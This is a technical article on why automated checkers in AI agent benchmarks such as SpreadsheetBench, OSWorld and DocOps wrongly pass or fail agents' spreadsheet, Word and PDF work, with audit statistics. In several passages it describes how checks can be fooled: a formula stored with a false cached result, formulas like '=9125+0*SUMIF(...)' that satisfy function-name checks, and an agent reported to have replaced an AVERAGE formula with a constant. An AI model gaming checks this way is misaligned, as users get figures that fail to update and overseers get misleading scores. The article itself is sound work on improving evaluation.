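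| The verifier looks for a formula but does not compare values | =SUM(B2:B3) | A formula | Pass: false acceptance |

The fourth fault is the hardest to notice because the verifier correctly passes the golden file when an author tests it. But it would also pass a file with any other formula, so testing it with a near-miss such as =SUM(B2:B3) would expose the fault.

A verifier can also run LibreOffice and still get no recalculation. LibreOffice's help pages list three settings for opening Excel files: never recalculate, always recalculate, or ask the user. By default, LibreOffice does not recalculate Excel formulas that refer to other cells, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* for XlsxWriter, another Python library for writing workbooks. XlsxWriter stores 0 as the result of every formula and sets a flag for the spreadsheet program to recalculate everything on opening. Excel does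 so, but a report in LibreOffice's bug tracker describes LibreOffice ignoring the flag. The sum in B5 would then still be 0, and the verifier would reject a correct workbook. The same formula written with openpyxl would pass, because openpyxl leaves the stored result empty, which forces LibreOffice to calculate it.

In the GNOME mailing-list message *xlsx recalculate on open*, however, a user reports that LibreOffice did show the calculated value for a simple XlsxWriter sum. Benchmark authors can avoid depending on the default by choosing "always recalculate". They can test the setting with a workbook that contains a correct formula and a deliberately wrong stored result, such as 999. If 999 is still there after the recalculation step, the step isn't working.

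Wrong stored results can also come from the agent. XlsxWriter lets a programmer supply a result along with the formula and does not check that the two agree. An agent could write =SUM(B2:B3) with a stored result of 250 when the cells add up to 200. A verifier that reads the stored value would pass the cell, but a user who opened the workbook in Excel would see 200.

### How closely LibreOffice matches Excel

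When a program recalculates the file, the checker's verdict depends on how that program calculates. In November 2026 GRID, the company whose agent scored 91.25% on SpreadsheetBench, published a comparison of 13 calculation engines, the parts of spreadsheet programs that work out formulas. The GRID Spreadsheet Benchmark takes about 102,500 test cases from eight open-source test suites. GRID recalculates each case in Excel, runs it through every engine and reports the share of results that match Excel's exactly. It also published the test suites and the code that runs them so others can repeat the comparison.

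LibreOffice matched Excel on 87.4% of the benchmark's cases, according to GRID's *How AI builds a spreadsheet* (2026). It missed 126 cases per 1,000, compared with 1.2 per 1,000 for GRID's own engine. Of the nearly 500 Excel functions tested, 16 passed every test in LibreOffice and 439 did in GRID's engine.

GRID sells its engine, so it has an interest in making LibreOffice look unreliable. Þorsteinsson (2025) acknowledged in an earlier comparison, *Comparison of spreadsheet software*, that the company could not be unbiased. The benchmark also grew out of tests GRID built while developing its engine, so the engine's near-perfect score partly reflects years of work on those tests. LibreOffice's score is less of a concern because Excel supplied the expected answers and anyone can rerun the cases.

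GRID says the test cases are mostly edge cases, such as unusual arguments and inputs that should produce an error, rather than the simple sums that fill most workbooks. A function that fails one of these tests may still work correctly in every formula an office worker would write, so the 87.4% does not mean that LibreOffice gets one cell in eight wrong in an ordinary workbook. Some differences from Excel also aren't mistakes. On the LibreOffice project's own test suite, the program agrees with Excel only about 84% of the time, partly because it converts units that Excel does not recognise and finds interest rates where Excel returns the error #NUM!.

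Such differences can still cause a checker to fail correct work or pass faulty work. If the golden file holds results from Excel and LibreOffice recalculates the agent's file, a correct formula can produce a different number and fail. If the expected answer came from LibreOffice or a Python script, an interest-rate formula can match it and pass, even though the user will see #NUM! in Excel.

A more useful figure for benchmark developers would come from ordinary workbooks. *Building a high performance spreadsheet engine* describes how GRID tests its own engine by recalculating thousands of real workbooks and comparing the results with the values that Excel or Google Sheets had stored in them. Benchmark developers could do the same with their golden files by saving them in Excel, recalculating copies in LibreOffice and counting the cells that change. Apart from cells with dates or random numbers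 that change anyway, each changed cell is one where the verifier might reject correct work.

### Files that work in LibreOffice but not in Excel

Some workbooks contain the right numbers but don't open properly in Excel. These faults are likely to get past both the agent and the verifier, because agents often use LibreOffice to check their own work. Willison (2026), in *Codex bundles LibreOffice*, found a 430 MB copy (approximate size) inside OpenAI's desktop app. GRID reports that Anthropic's published spreadsheet instructions also have its models recalculate with LibreOffice.

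Missing function prefixes cause one such fault. Excel displays =XLOOKUP(...), but the file must contain =_xlfn.XLOOKUP(...), because Microsoft added the function after it first specified the format. XlsxWriter's *Working with Formulas* lists well over a hundred functions that need a prefix. Some need two, and names defined inside a LAMBDA formula need a different one. XlsxWriter adds the prefix to XLOOKUP automatically, but openpyxl leaves the prefix to whoever writes the formula, and language models tend to write formulas as people type them in Excel. Without the prefix, the XLOOKUP cell shows #NAME? in Excel. A LET formula without its prefixes makes Excel report a problem with the whole file.

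A verifier that only looks for the word "XLOOKUP" will wrongly accept a faulty formula that lacks the `_xlfn.` prefix. If it instead compares the formula's text with "=XLOOKUP(...)" as Excel displays it, it will wrongly reject a correctly written cell, because the formula in the file includes the prefix.

What-if tables are a second source of trouble. Financial models use them to show, for example, a company's estimated share price at several discount rates and growth rates. Excel stores such a table as a single definition that covers a block of cells. In *Problem with Calc 6.2 Multiple Operations*, a LibreOffice developer's reply to a user, Rathke (2019) explains that LibreOffice saves a TABLE() formula in each cell instead. Excel has no such formula, so it reports a problem with the file and offers a repair that turns every cell in the table into a fixed number. The numbers are correct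 at first but don't update when someone changes the discount rate.

GRID was still describing this fault in November 2026, seven years after Rathke's explanation. If the agent's own software saved the workbook through LibreOffice, a verifier that compares values will falsely accept the damaged table. If the agent delivered a sound table but the verifier saved it through LibreOffice before inspecting it, a check for the table will falsely reject the work because of damage the verifier caused. The verifier can avoid this false rejection by recalculating a copy to get the values and inspecting the original for everything else. Anthropic's instructions now protect the agent's file in a similar way, by having LibreOffice recalculate a copy and putting only the values back into the workbook.

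Other files are faulty before LibreOffice opens them. Excel requires the headings of a formal table to be text, but an agent creating columns for 2025 and 2026 may write the headings as numbers. It may also name a table Q1, which Excel reads as a cell address. LibreOffice opens, recalculates and saves these workbooks without an error, while Excel reports a problem with their content. A verifier that relies on LibreOffice will falsely accept them. Authors can write checks for these two mistakes, but opening the file in Excel would also find mistakes they had not thought of.

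### Recalculating both files in one program

A verifier can avoid differences between engines by recalculating the agent's file and the golden file in the same program. If LibreOffice calculates an interest rate differently from other programs, both files will show the same figure and a correct formula will pass. Volatile functions such as TODAY() will also match if the verifier recalculates both files on the same day. Random numbers will still differ, and the method doesn't help if the golden file contains typed results instead of formulas.

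Recalculating both files in the same program can also produce the same error in both. If LibreOffice cannot evaluate a function and returns an error, the correct formula still matches, but so does a wrong formula that returns the same error. Benchmark authors should therefore check every error value in a recalculated golden file before using it.

Excel is the better program for recalculating workbooks that the user will open in Excel. In SpreadsheetBench's standard procedure, as Sigurðarson describes it, the agent's code edits the workbook, Excel recalculates it, and the script then compares the cells. LibreOffice is easier to run on the Linux servers that host most agents, and it runs quickly enough to recalculate every workbook. GRID measured a median of 1.6 seconds per workbook, most of it spent starting the program. At that rate, the 2,729 workbooks in the original SpreadsheetBench would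 take about 73 minutes.

### Checking the formula as well as the value

A verifier can test the formula and the value separately, as DocOps does for Excel tasks, and so catch a 250 that was typed in rather than calculated. It is harder to decide which formulas to accept. A check that accepts any formula passes =250, while one that requires the same text as the golden file can reject =B2+B3+B4 even though it is correct. Requiring a particular function is a compromise that works when the task's instructions name one, but in other tasks it rejects valid alternatives.

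A formula check cannot replace calculation either. In one SpreadsheetBench task, a user asks why a running counter in cell B323 doesn't work. The formula takes the largest number in a range that includes B323, so the cell depends on its own result. The formula looks plausible, and a check for its presence would pass the unrepaired workbook. The circular reference appears only when a program tries to calculate the formula.

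### Changing an input

The most direct way to test whether a workbook calculates is to change a number and check that the results change correctly. The verifier copies the agent's workbook, changes B3 from 80 to 90, forces a recalculation and checks that B5 has risen from 250 to 260. A typed 250 or =250 stays the same, so the test also catches fixed values calculated by a Python script, which SpreadsheetBench's three workbooks per question miss. The formula =B2+B3+B4 passes, because the test does not depend on how the agent wrote the formula. *Teach IBM Bob to Build Editable Excel Reports with GridCraft* (Eisele, 2026) uses the same idea on a report built by an agent, changing an assumption and comparing the new result with the original calculation.

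A recalculation test can miss errors if it changes the wrong inputs. The formula =SUM(B2:B3)+50 gives 250 and responds correctly to a change in B3, but it ignores B4. The verifier could add 1 to B2, 10 to B3 and 100 to B4 at once. The total should rise by 111, and a rise of only 11 would show that B4 is missing. In longer calculations, a change near the start tests more cells. Another SpreadsheetBench task asks for 39 years of accumulated savings, where each year's total depends on the previous one. Changing the first deposit should alter all 39 totals, while changing the last should alter only one. Formulas with conditions need test inputs on both sides of the condition. If a discount starts at £1,000, raising an order from £200 to £300 doesn't test whether the discount is applied.

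The test can wrongly reject good work if the recalculation fails. A LibreOffice bug report about version 4.0 describes the program reusing old stored values because its default was never to recalculate. A correct total would then appear not to respond to the changed input. Changing the input with openpyxl reduces this risk, because saving the copy removes the old results and LibreOffice has to calculate new ones.

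An agent can also fail the test by entering fixed values when the user didn't need a formula. Someone who asks for last year's sales figures in a column may only need fixed numbers, and a verifier that rejects them would enforce a requirement that the task did not state. Task authors need to specify in the instruction whether values must update, for example by saying that the total must change when the amounts change.

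## OSWorld: repaired checkers and an audit of recorded failures

OSWorld's 369 tasks take place on a virtual Ubuntu computer with programs such as LibreOffice, the Chrome browser and the Thunderbird email program. Its checkers read many kinds of file, and some also depend on live websites. The XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released the benchmark in April 2024 and repaired it in July 2025. Outside researchers have since reviewed the tasks and the checkers' verdicts, and their reviews give a rough idea of how often the checkers are wrong.

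### From task file to score

Each task is a short text file containing an instruction, commands that prepare the computer, and an evaluator. In one example from OSWorld's documentation, a user wants the web page on screen saved to the desktop as a PDF, with no margins and the default file name. The evaluator specifies a comparison function, compare_pdfs, and the path where the agent's PDF should be. It also specifies how to obtain the golden file, in this case by making a second PDF from the same web address.

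Getter functions fetch the two files, and metric functions compare them. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluation functions and spent about two hours per task developing and examining the evaluation.

Creating the golden file during grading protects the PDF task against some changes to the web page. If the page's author adds a paragraph, it appears in both PDFs. But the path to the agent's file is fixed, and Chrome takes the default filename from the page's title. If the author changed the title, the agent would save a correct PDF under a different name, the getter wouldn't find it, and the task would fail. Task files have a field for the risk of such changes, and the documentation sets it to "medium" for this task.

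The metric returns a number from 0 to 1. Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible, often because they ask for a feature the program lacks. An agent passes these tasks by declaring failure, so an agent that declared failure on every task without changing any files would score about 8%.

### Three hundred reported faults

Before OSWorld's release, each task was attempted by two authors who had not written it, and the team spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that outside institutions still found about 300 faults in the next 15 months. About ten people spent two months fixing them. If they worked full time, the repair took over 3,000 hours, roughly eight times the hours spent on the original checks. The lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

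Two people trying a task may find two ways of doing it, but the many agents that companies later ran found others. One task asked for a custom background in the code editor VS Code. The annotators had marked this as impossible because the editor has no such setting. An agent could do it by installing an extension, but the checker then marked the attempt as a failure.

Many other faults arose outside the comparison. Websites changed their layout or blocked the agent as a robot. In one Writer task, the user asked for a screenshot to go "where my cursor is located". The setup program pressed the down key eight times to move the cursor to the ninth line, but the key presses had no effect if Writer had not finished loading. If an agent then put the screenshot at the cursor, its position would not match the golden file.

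The reports came largely from organisations that build or test agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. These organisations have much more reason to look into tasks their agents failed than tasks their agents passed, so the reports probably contain too few false acceptances. Most of the document and spreadsheet repairs that XLANG Lab lists make a comparison more lenient.

The lab tried to change the checkers and leave the instructions alone, so that scores would stay comparable. Shortcut's repair of SpreadsheetBench mostly changed the instructions, rewriting 375 of them. Keeping a vague instruction preserves the way real users ask for things, but the checker then has to accept every reasonable reading of it.

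### Document and spreadsheet repairs

The comparison of Word files used to be all-or-nothing. It now returns a score between 0 and 1 based on how closely the two files match, so the agent no longer fails the whole task over a stray difference. But an untouched file can also score well. If the task is to correct one sentence in a letter of 40 sentences, the original letter already matches 39 of them, or 97.5%. Running the checker on untouched files (a no-op test) would reveal this problem, but XLANG Lab does not report doing so.

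The repaired function for comparing e-books averages partial scores instead of multiplying them, which can change the result substantially. If ten chapters each match at 95%, multiplying gives 60% and averaging gives 95%. If nine chapters match perfectly and the tenth is missing, multiplying gives zero and averaging gives 90%, which seems high for a book without its last chapter.

For PDFs, the lab added tolerance for small differences in margins and formatting. It also began comparing page images by perceptual hashing, which reduces each image to a short code that changes little when the image does. This prevents false rejections when two programs draw the same page slightly differently. But a wrong digit in an invoice total also barely changes the page image, so documents with important figures need a separate text check. Tolerance for margins could also lead the checker to accept a wrong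 result in the Chrome task, where the user asked for the margins to be removed.

The spreadsheet comparison now ignores formatting that doesn't affect the content, such as a dollar sign in a currency column. An agent that enters 1200 no longer fails because the golden file shows $1,200. But if the instruction asks for amounts to appear in dollars, the task needs a separate check for the dollar sign.

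The old checkers also rejected some formulas that were equivalent to the golden file's but written differently. XLANG Lab changed the comparison to handle both calculated and manually entered data. The new comparison should accept a correct =B2+B3+B4 where the golden file has =SUM(B2:B4), but it could also accept a typed 250 in place of the formula.

The lab added precise cell ranges for operations such as "fill all blank cells", which could mean every empty cell in the sheet or only those in the table. It also installed all the fonts that the Writer and Impress tasks use, because a missing font can change a document's formatting even if the agent does nothing wrong.

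When an instruction had several good answers, the lab often kept the instruction and added golden files. In one task, the agent must join two CSV files (plain-text tables), but the instruction doesn't specify whether to keep the second file's header row. The evaluator now compares the result with each accepted version and gives full marks if any matches.

### Double spacing and the empty line

Another task asks the agent to set the first two paragraphs of a document, which are separated by an empty line, to double line spacing. Selecting each paragraph separately leaves the empty line at single spacing, while dragging the mouse over both paragraphs changes the empty line too. The two resulting documents have the same text, and both satisfy the instruction.

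Writer stores an empty line as a paragraph with its own spacing, so a function that compares spacing paragraph by paragraph finds a difference between the two correct documents. The table shows what an exact comparison would do if the only golden file came from an annotator who selected the paragraphs separately, and then if a second golden file were added for the other method.

| Agent's method | First paragraph | Empty line | Second paragraph | One golden file | Two golden files |
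|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects each paragraph separately | Double | Single | Double | Pass | Pass |
| Selects everything at once | Double | Double | Double | Fail: false rejection | Pass |
| Counts the empty line as the second paragraph | Double | Double | Single | Fail | Fail |
| Changes nothing | Single | Single | Single | Fail | Fail |

Partial credit would not solve this problem. If the function counted matching paragraphs, the entirely correct document in the second row would score two out of three against the single golden file. With both golden files, the faulty document in the third row would also score two out of three, because it differs from the second golden file in only one paragraph.

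OSWorld's task files can list several comparisons, joined with "or" if one match is enough or with "and" if all must match. The documentation describes a Writer task whose evaluator compares one result file with three expected outcomes.

The number of golden files needed grows quickly when a task allows several independent choices. A document with three empty lines, each of which can have either of two spacings, has eight correct versions. It is simpler to write a function that ignores the spacing of empty paragraphs. OSWorld has a function that ignores new lines when comparing Word files, but that leniency is appropriate only when blank lines are irrelevant to the request.

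### Errors that remained after the repair

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, later reviewed the 361 tasks that most evaluators run, which exclude eight that need a Google Drive account. One reviewer examined every task, and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. They estimated that about 10% of the tasks had errors serious enough to make them invalid. Epoch AI considers this rate typical of AI benchmarks.

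In one of these tasks, the golden file was wrong. The user asks the agent to export a table and write code that finds the "medium price", replacing empty values with the average. The golden file has 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. The checker therefore fails an agent that does the same calculation as Epoch AI and passes one that repeats the annotator's mistake. Adjusting the comparison function would not help unless the tolerance were so wide that it accepted many other wrong prices.

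The checker for one car-rental task was too strict. The user asked to see cars available at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, sorted by number of seats, and did not mention a time. The checker required 12 p.m. on both days, so an agent that searched from 10 a.m. would fail.

The checker for one spreadsheet task had the opposite fault. The cells are too large for the user to click on the right one, and the agent has to zoom out "a little bit". The sheet opens at 260%, and the checker tests only whether the final zoom level is lower. Epoch AI's reviewers found that a click in the wrong part of the zoom bar could shrink the sheet to 10%, which would pass but be useless to the user.

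Besides the invalid tasks, Epoch AI found many with ambiguous instructions. In one, the agent has to align the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several boxes are also grouped. One reviewer thought the task was hopelessly unclear, while the other correctly guessed the intended meaning.

Epoch AI reasoned that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because people completed 72% in the original study. The share could be higher, though, since a person can pass an ambiguous task by happening to choose the annotator's interpretation.

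### Scores from different versions

Every repair makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks correctly and the checkers never accept wrong work. If repairs cut the false-rejection rate from 14% to 7%, the recorded score rises from 68.8% to 74.4% even though the agent hasn't changed. For this reason, Xie and colleagues tell users of the repaired benchmark to compare their results only with others from the repaired version.

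According to Epoch AI, the July 2025 release updated most instructions, which is hard to reconcile with XLANG Lab's statement that it changed them only when absolutely necessary. Epoch AI also found that the maintainers had altered about 10% of the instructions since July. Tasks can also change because about 10% of them rely on live data from the internet. For example, the checker for one hotel search looks for elements at exact positions in the code of a TripAdvisor page, so a redesign of the site could make the task unsolvable.

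Evaluators also do not always run the same tasks. Xie and colleagues accept OSWorld results on either 369 or 361 tasks, while a version for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, supports only 246. In March 2026, the Inspect version's developers tied it to one dated copy of the OSWorld code, which keeps later results comparable with each other. In April, they repaired a fault in their version. Some checkers read the list of commands that an agent typed, but the system had not been saving each command to disk in time, so a checker could miss one that the agent had run.

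XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. Epoch AI treats it as a separate benchmark because its tasks are much longer and have many weighted checkpoints.

### An audit of 150 failures

Reviewing tasks can reveal faulty checkers, but not how often they misjudge real work. To address this, Dong and colleagues examined 158 recorded failures from five benchmarks in July 2026. Sixty came from three agents' published runs on the repaired OSWorld, and 98 came from AgentRewardBench, a public collection of web agents' runs. A program selected the failures at random while spreading them across agents and, for OSWorld, across application types. The researchers used eight to calibrate their written instructions for reviewers and audited the other 150.

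Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed all 150 recorded failures. Each model used the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots to label each failure as genuine, a false rejection, the result of a broken task, or unclear. For genuine failures, the models also classified what the agent had done wrong.

Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the cases: the 74 on which the models had disagreed in any way and 30 on which they had agreed. Neither group saw the models' answers or the other group's. The human groups' verdict was final when they agreed, and a majority vote decided the cases on which they disagreed. For the other 46 cases, Dong and colleagues used the verdict the two models shared.

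In the audit, 23 of the 150 recorded failures (15.3%) were wrong. Sixteen (10.7%) were false rejections and seven (4.7%) came from broken tasks. The 95% Wilson interval for the total is 10.4% to 22.0%, and the table uses the same formula for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Failures examined | False rejections | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% | 9.8–29.4% |
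| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% | 9.7–41.9% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% | 4.5–32.1% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0–13.8% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% | 9.7–41.9% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% | 10.4–22.0% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same total for different reasons. WebArena runs on self-hosted copies of websites, and its errors came from matching an agent's answer with expected text. In one case, an agent correctly listed the five of a forum's top ten posts that recommended a single book, and the checker still failed it. WebArena's answer matching has also since been repaired. AssistantBench sends agents to the open web, where one agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google.

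The repaired version of OSWorld had both kinds of error. In eight cases the checker did not recognise the agent's valid solution. One of the broken tasks required the agent to display the battery percentage, but the virtual computer had no battery information, so no agent could have completed it.

Separating the two causes is useful because they need different repairs. A better comparison would have prevented the false rejections, but not the failures caused by a broken search engine.

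### How far the reviewers agreed

The interval of 10.4% to 22.0% accounts for sampling error from choosing 150 failures, but not for differences in reviewers' standards. On the 104 cases that all four reviewers examined, Claude Sonnet judged 7.7% of the recorded failures wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each judged 13.5% wrong, and the other human group 20.2%.

The two models gave the same verdict on 92.7% of the 150 cases. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71. The human groups agreed on 85.6% of their 104 cases, with a kappa of 0.59. Kappa between a person and a model was only 0.19 to 0.32.

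Dong and colleagues note that the 104 cases include every disagreement between the models, so they are harder than average. This explains only part of the gap, because the models' overall agreement implies that they differed on the verdict in just 11 cases. Most of the 74 disagreements must have been about the reason for a genuine failure. It seems more likely that people and models differed somewhat on what counted as an acceptable result. The 46 cases that no person reviewed are therefore the weakest part of the evidence.

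The reviewers also needed screenshots to catch many of the checker's errors. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and detected 8 false rejections instead of 14. Claude Sonnet changed 13 verdicts and detected 6 instead of 10. An audit based only on text logs would have missed about 40% of the false rejections that these models could find.

### What zero errors in 24 means

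WorkArena had no wrong verdicts among 24 failures. If 15% of its recorded failures were wrong verdicts, a sample of 24 would contain none only about 2% of the time. This is good evidence that WorkArena's rate is below the average for the five benchmarks.

The sample is much weaker evidence that the error rate is close to zero. If the true rate were 10%, a sample of this size would still contain no errors about 8% of the time. The interval extends up to 13.8%, and one of the 24 cases was unclear.

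WorkArena plausibly does well on this test because its tasks ask for particular values in particular fields, which leaves less room for an unexpected correct answer than a request to edit a document does. But the same design can miss unrequested changes, as the separate audit of AppWorld and WorkArena found. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their study could not have detected this fault in any of the five benchmarks.

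### Passes without an audit

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that an audit of passing runs remains to be done. Epoch AI's zoom task shows that an OSWorld checker can accept a useless result, but that checker errs only if an agent shrinks the sheet to 10%. Only a review of passing runs would show how often agents produce such results.

Cui and colleagues report that this agent scored 55.9% on 361 tasks. If the review covered the same run, the agent passed about 202 tasks and failed about 159, and the 34 agreed false rejections would be 21% of the failures. The share in Dong and colleagues' OSWorld sample was 14%, but chance could easily explain the difference.

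On these assumptions, the agent's true success rate would be about 62%, six points above the recorded score. If one in twenty recorded passes was wrong, the true rate would be about 59%. Both figures are uncertain because the 14% comes from only 57 failures.

If checkers wrongly rejected a fixed 10% of correct results, even a perfect agent would score only about 90%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, showed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026 and the best agent, from the company Intelligence Indeed, at 90.2%. The leading agent is unlikely to be perfect, so either checkers rejected fewer of its correct results or they accepted some incorrect ones. The rejection rate may have been lower because the tasks had been repaired further, or because the agent was better at producing the specific result each checker accepts.

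A score of 90.2% leaves about 35 of 361 tasks unsolved, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 36 invalid tasks. These may not be the same tasks, because a lax checker makes an invalid task easier to pass and the maintainers may have fixed others since the review. One person could check all 35 results in a few days and determine how many of the failures were the agent's fault.

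## DocOps: testing the structure of Word, Excel and PDF files

When OSWorld compares a document with a golden file, each new valid variant requires another golden file or a looser comparison. *DocOps*, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Baidu released in July 2026, avoids this by checking the finished file against a list of conditions.

### 210 tasks in four formats

The benchmark has 210 tasks on Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. Fifty tasks need a single edit, such as moving a slide, and 40 combine several edits in one file. Another 60 are longer workflows in one file, and the last 60 draw on several documents.

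The team began with 600 possible sources, mostly requests from online communities, and kept 482 as a pool of ideas, dropping those that depended on outside services or had no result a program could check. They used a standard prompt to turn the requests into specifications, which list the edits and what must stay unchanged, and then built small files to match. One reviewer compared the instructions with the files and caught errors such as a request to edit slide 2 of a one-slide presentation.

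The best result came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (since superseded), which completed 67.1% of the tasks when running in Codex with written guidance on each file format. It completed only 13.8% when it had to use a fixed set of document commands instead of writing its own code. Averaged over all its setups, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 72.5% on single edits to 23.7% on tasks with several documents.

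Success rates across all models fell most on Excel files, from 43.3% for combined edits to 5.8% for long workflows. On PDFs, they fell from 38.6% to 23.3%. *DocOps* attributes the steeper Excel decline to formulas and references between cells, which let one mistake spread. That is plausible, but verifier errors may also contribute. A task fails if any condition fails, and longer tasks tend to have more conditions. If each of 20 conditions independently rejected correct work 1% of the time, the verifier would reject it about 18% of the time. The paper does not break down verifier errors by format or difficulty.

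There are three kinds of conditions. Structural conditions check for objects such as formulas, headings and tables. Keyword conditions check for particular words, which leaves the agent some freedom in phrasing. Preservation conditions check that specified parts of the file, such as other worksheets, are unchanged.

### A total in an Excel workbook

In one task, cells I3 and I4 of a sheet called Cost Tracker must hold the total maintenance and operations costs. Another sheet, Code Map, apparently assigns cost codes to these categories. The verifier in the paper works as follows:

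1. It opens the workbook and checks that I3 and I4 both begin with "=", so a typed number fails.
2. It searches the formula in I3 for SUMIF, which adds the amounts in rows that meet a condition, or SUMPRODUCT, which can do the same by multiplying columns.
3. It reads the Code Map, recomputes the totals from the workbook and checks them against 9,125.00 and 3,385.00.

*DocOps* reports no errors in this verifier, but some invented formulas show where such conditions could fail. Suppose that codes M1 and M2 belong to maintenance, and that the Cost Tracker has codes in column B and amounts in column D. Each of these entries displays 9,125:

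| Content of I3 | Begins with "=" | Has SUMIF or SUMPRODUCT | Stays correct when the data change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9125 | No | No | No |
| =9125 | Yes | No | No |
| =9125+0*SUMIF(B:B,"M1",D:D) | Yes | Yes | No |
| =SUMIF(B:B,"M1",D:D)+SUMIF(B:B,"M2",D:D) | Yes | Yes | Only while the Code Map stays the same |
| =SUM(FILTER(D2:D60, XLOOKUP(B2:B60, codes, categories)="Maintenance")) | Yes | No | Yes |

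The last formula looks up each row's category in the Code Map and sums the maintenance amounts. It is correct, but the verifier would reject it because it uses neither of the two functions. The list could include FILTER, but Excel has other ways to sum selected rows, and each would need its own entry.

The formula with two SUMIFs is a more natural mistake than the one that multiplies by zero. An agent could read the Code Map once and type the codes into the formula, and the total would be right until someone moved M2 to another category. *DocOps* describes its Excel verifiers as rejecting formulas that do not use the required source ranges. This check would catch the mistake only if the Code Map were one of those ranges.

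The published code searches for a function name only in I3. Whether =3385 would pass in I4 depends on a helper function that the paper does not include. If that function only compared totals, the typed-in number would pass. Changing the inputs and recalculating would give the right verdict on all five entries without a list of approved functions, as long as the test changed both a category and a cost.

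In OfficeEditBench, Wu and Wu test whether a workbook's formulas respond to changes in the source data. In one task, a workbook from an agent called WorkBuddy passed the numerical checks but failed this test. The person who ran the agent reported that it had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant.

### Real headings and tables in Word

Word normally recognises headings by their style, a named group of properties such as "Heading 1", so it may not treat a line of large bold text as a heading even if it looks like one. Word uses these styles to build a table of contents and let readers jump between sections.

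The *DocOps* Word verifier collects every paragraph with a heading style and compares the list with the required sequence. If a heading is only an ordinary paragraph in large bold type, it is missing from the list and the document fails. The verifier then compares the paragraphs under particular headings with the exact lines required, which tests whether the text is in the right section. It also selects a table by its position in the document, checks that the top-left cell contains "Item" and counts the columns. Columns of text lined up with tabs fail because the file contains no table object. The PowerPoint verifier likewise requires a real table instead of text boxes arranged in a grid.

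These conditions could also reject good documents. Matching exact lines works for a task that moves existing text, but not for one that asks the agent to write a summary. If an agent adds a small table near the beginning, the verifier may check that table instead of the intended one. A company template may use a style called "Chapter title" that Word treats as a top-level heading, and a verifier that checks only for style names beginning with "Heading" would miss it.

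### Runs, styles and direct formatting

Word paragraphs store their text in runs, as Microsoft's *Splitting Runs in Open XML Word Processing Document Paragraphs* explains. A run is a stretch of text with the same formatting, but Word can also start a new run in the middle of a word. docxperiments' *Adding Multiple Runs* shows a saved file in which "without" is split into two runs, "witho" and "ut", with a bookmark between them.

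A verifier that searches one run at a time would not find "without" in that file. This causes a false rejection if the task requires the word. The same method causes a false acceptance if the task is to remove a former supplier's name and the file still contains it, split into "Har" and "low". The verifier can avoid both errors by joining the runs before it searches. To check formatting, it still has to examine the individual runs, since "Har" may be bold and "low" may not.

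Formatting in a Word file can come from a style or be applied directly to a piece of text. In python-docx, the library that many Word checkers use, an alignment of None means that the paragraph has no directly applied value, according to python-docx's *Text-related objects*. The paragraph may still be centred by its style. Bold works the same way. The documentation of skelmis-docx, a modified version of python-docx, lists True, False and None as the possible values, where None means that the run inherits the setting from its style. A verifier that accepts only True would reject a heading that is bold only because of its style.

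Checking only the style can cause the opposite error. Direct formatting overrides the style, as the software company UniDoc notes in its documentation. If a task asks for blue headings, an agent can make the style blue while a heading with direct formatting stays black. A verifier that reads the colour only from the style would wrongly pass that document.

Each style also has an internal identifier, such as "Heading1", that links paragraphs to it. A program can renumber all the identifiers without changing how the document looks. WorkBuddy failed five Word tasks in OfficeEditBench, and the person who ran the test blamed renumbering. Wu and Wu could not confirm this because their logs do not record the identifiers. Three of the five files also failed checks on the requested edit.

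Page breaks can also be represented in several ways. A blank first page in Word can come from a page-break character, a section break, a paragraph set to start on a new page, or a series of empty lines. *DocOps* reports that one of its verifiers rejected a file in which the agent had correctly removed the blank first page, because the verifier's condition depended on one way of storing a page break.

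### Page order and bookmarks in a PDF

PDF files can contain bookmarks, which form a clickable outline beside the pages. An agent that reorders the pages may also have to rebuild this outline, so the PDF verifier in *DocOps* tests both the page order and the bookmarks. It extracts the text of each page and checks that the first page starts with "Scope", the second with "Findings" and the third with "Recommendations". It then compares the bookmarks with an expected list of six titles and their levels, in which "Site A" and "Site B" are nested under "Findings".

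The published code does not check where the bookmarks lead. An agent could put the pages and titles in the right order but leave the "Recommendations" bookmark pointing to the page where that section used to be, and the verifier would still pass the file.

The page test depends on how a program extracts text. A PDF page consists largely of instructions to draw characters at particular positions, and the drawing order can differ from the reading order. Some extraction tools follow the drawing order, while others sort the text by position. If a page number or the word "Confidential" comes out before the title, the extracted text no longer starts with "Recommendations", and the verifier rejects a page that is in the right place. A scanned page may contain only an image, with no text to extract.

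Extraction order can also hide a mistake. If an agent draws "Findings" first but places it at the bottom of the page, a tool that follows the drawing order will still return it first. A page titled "Findings from last year" would also pass, because the verifier checks only how the text begins. *DocOps* does not report any of these PDF errors, and its small synthetic files may make them uncommon. They are more likely in ordinary reports with running headers or two columns of text.

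### Layout, unwanted changes and meaning

Conditions on objects and text usually test little of how the finished page looks. A table can run off the edge of the page, or a heading can end up alone at the bottom, without any change to heading styles or cell text. Finding such faults requires a program to lay out the pages and then a person, a model or another rule to judge the result.

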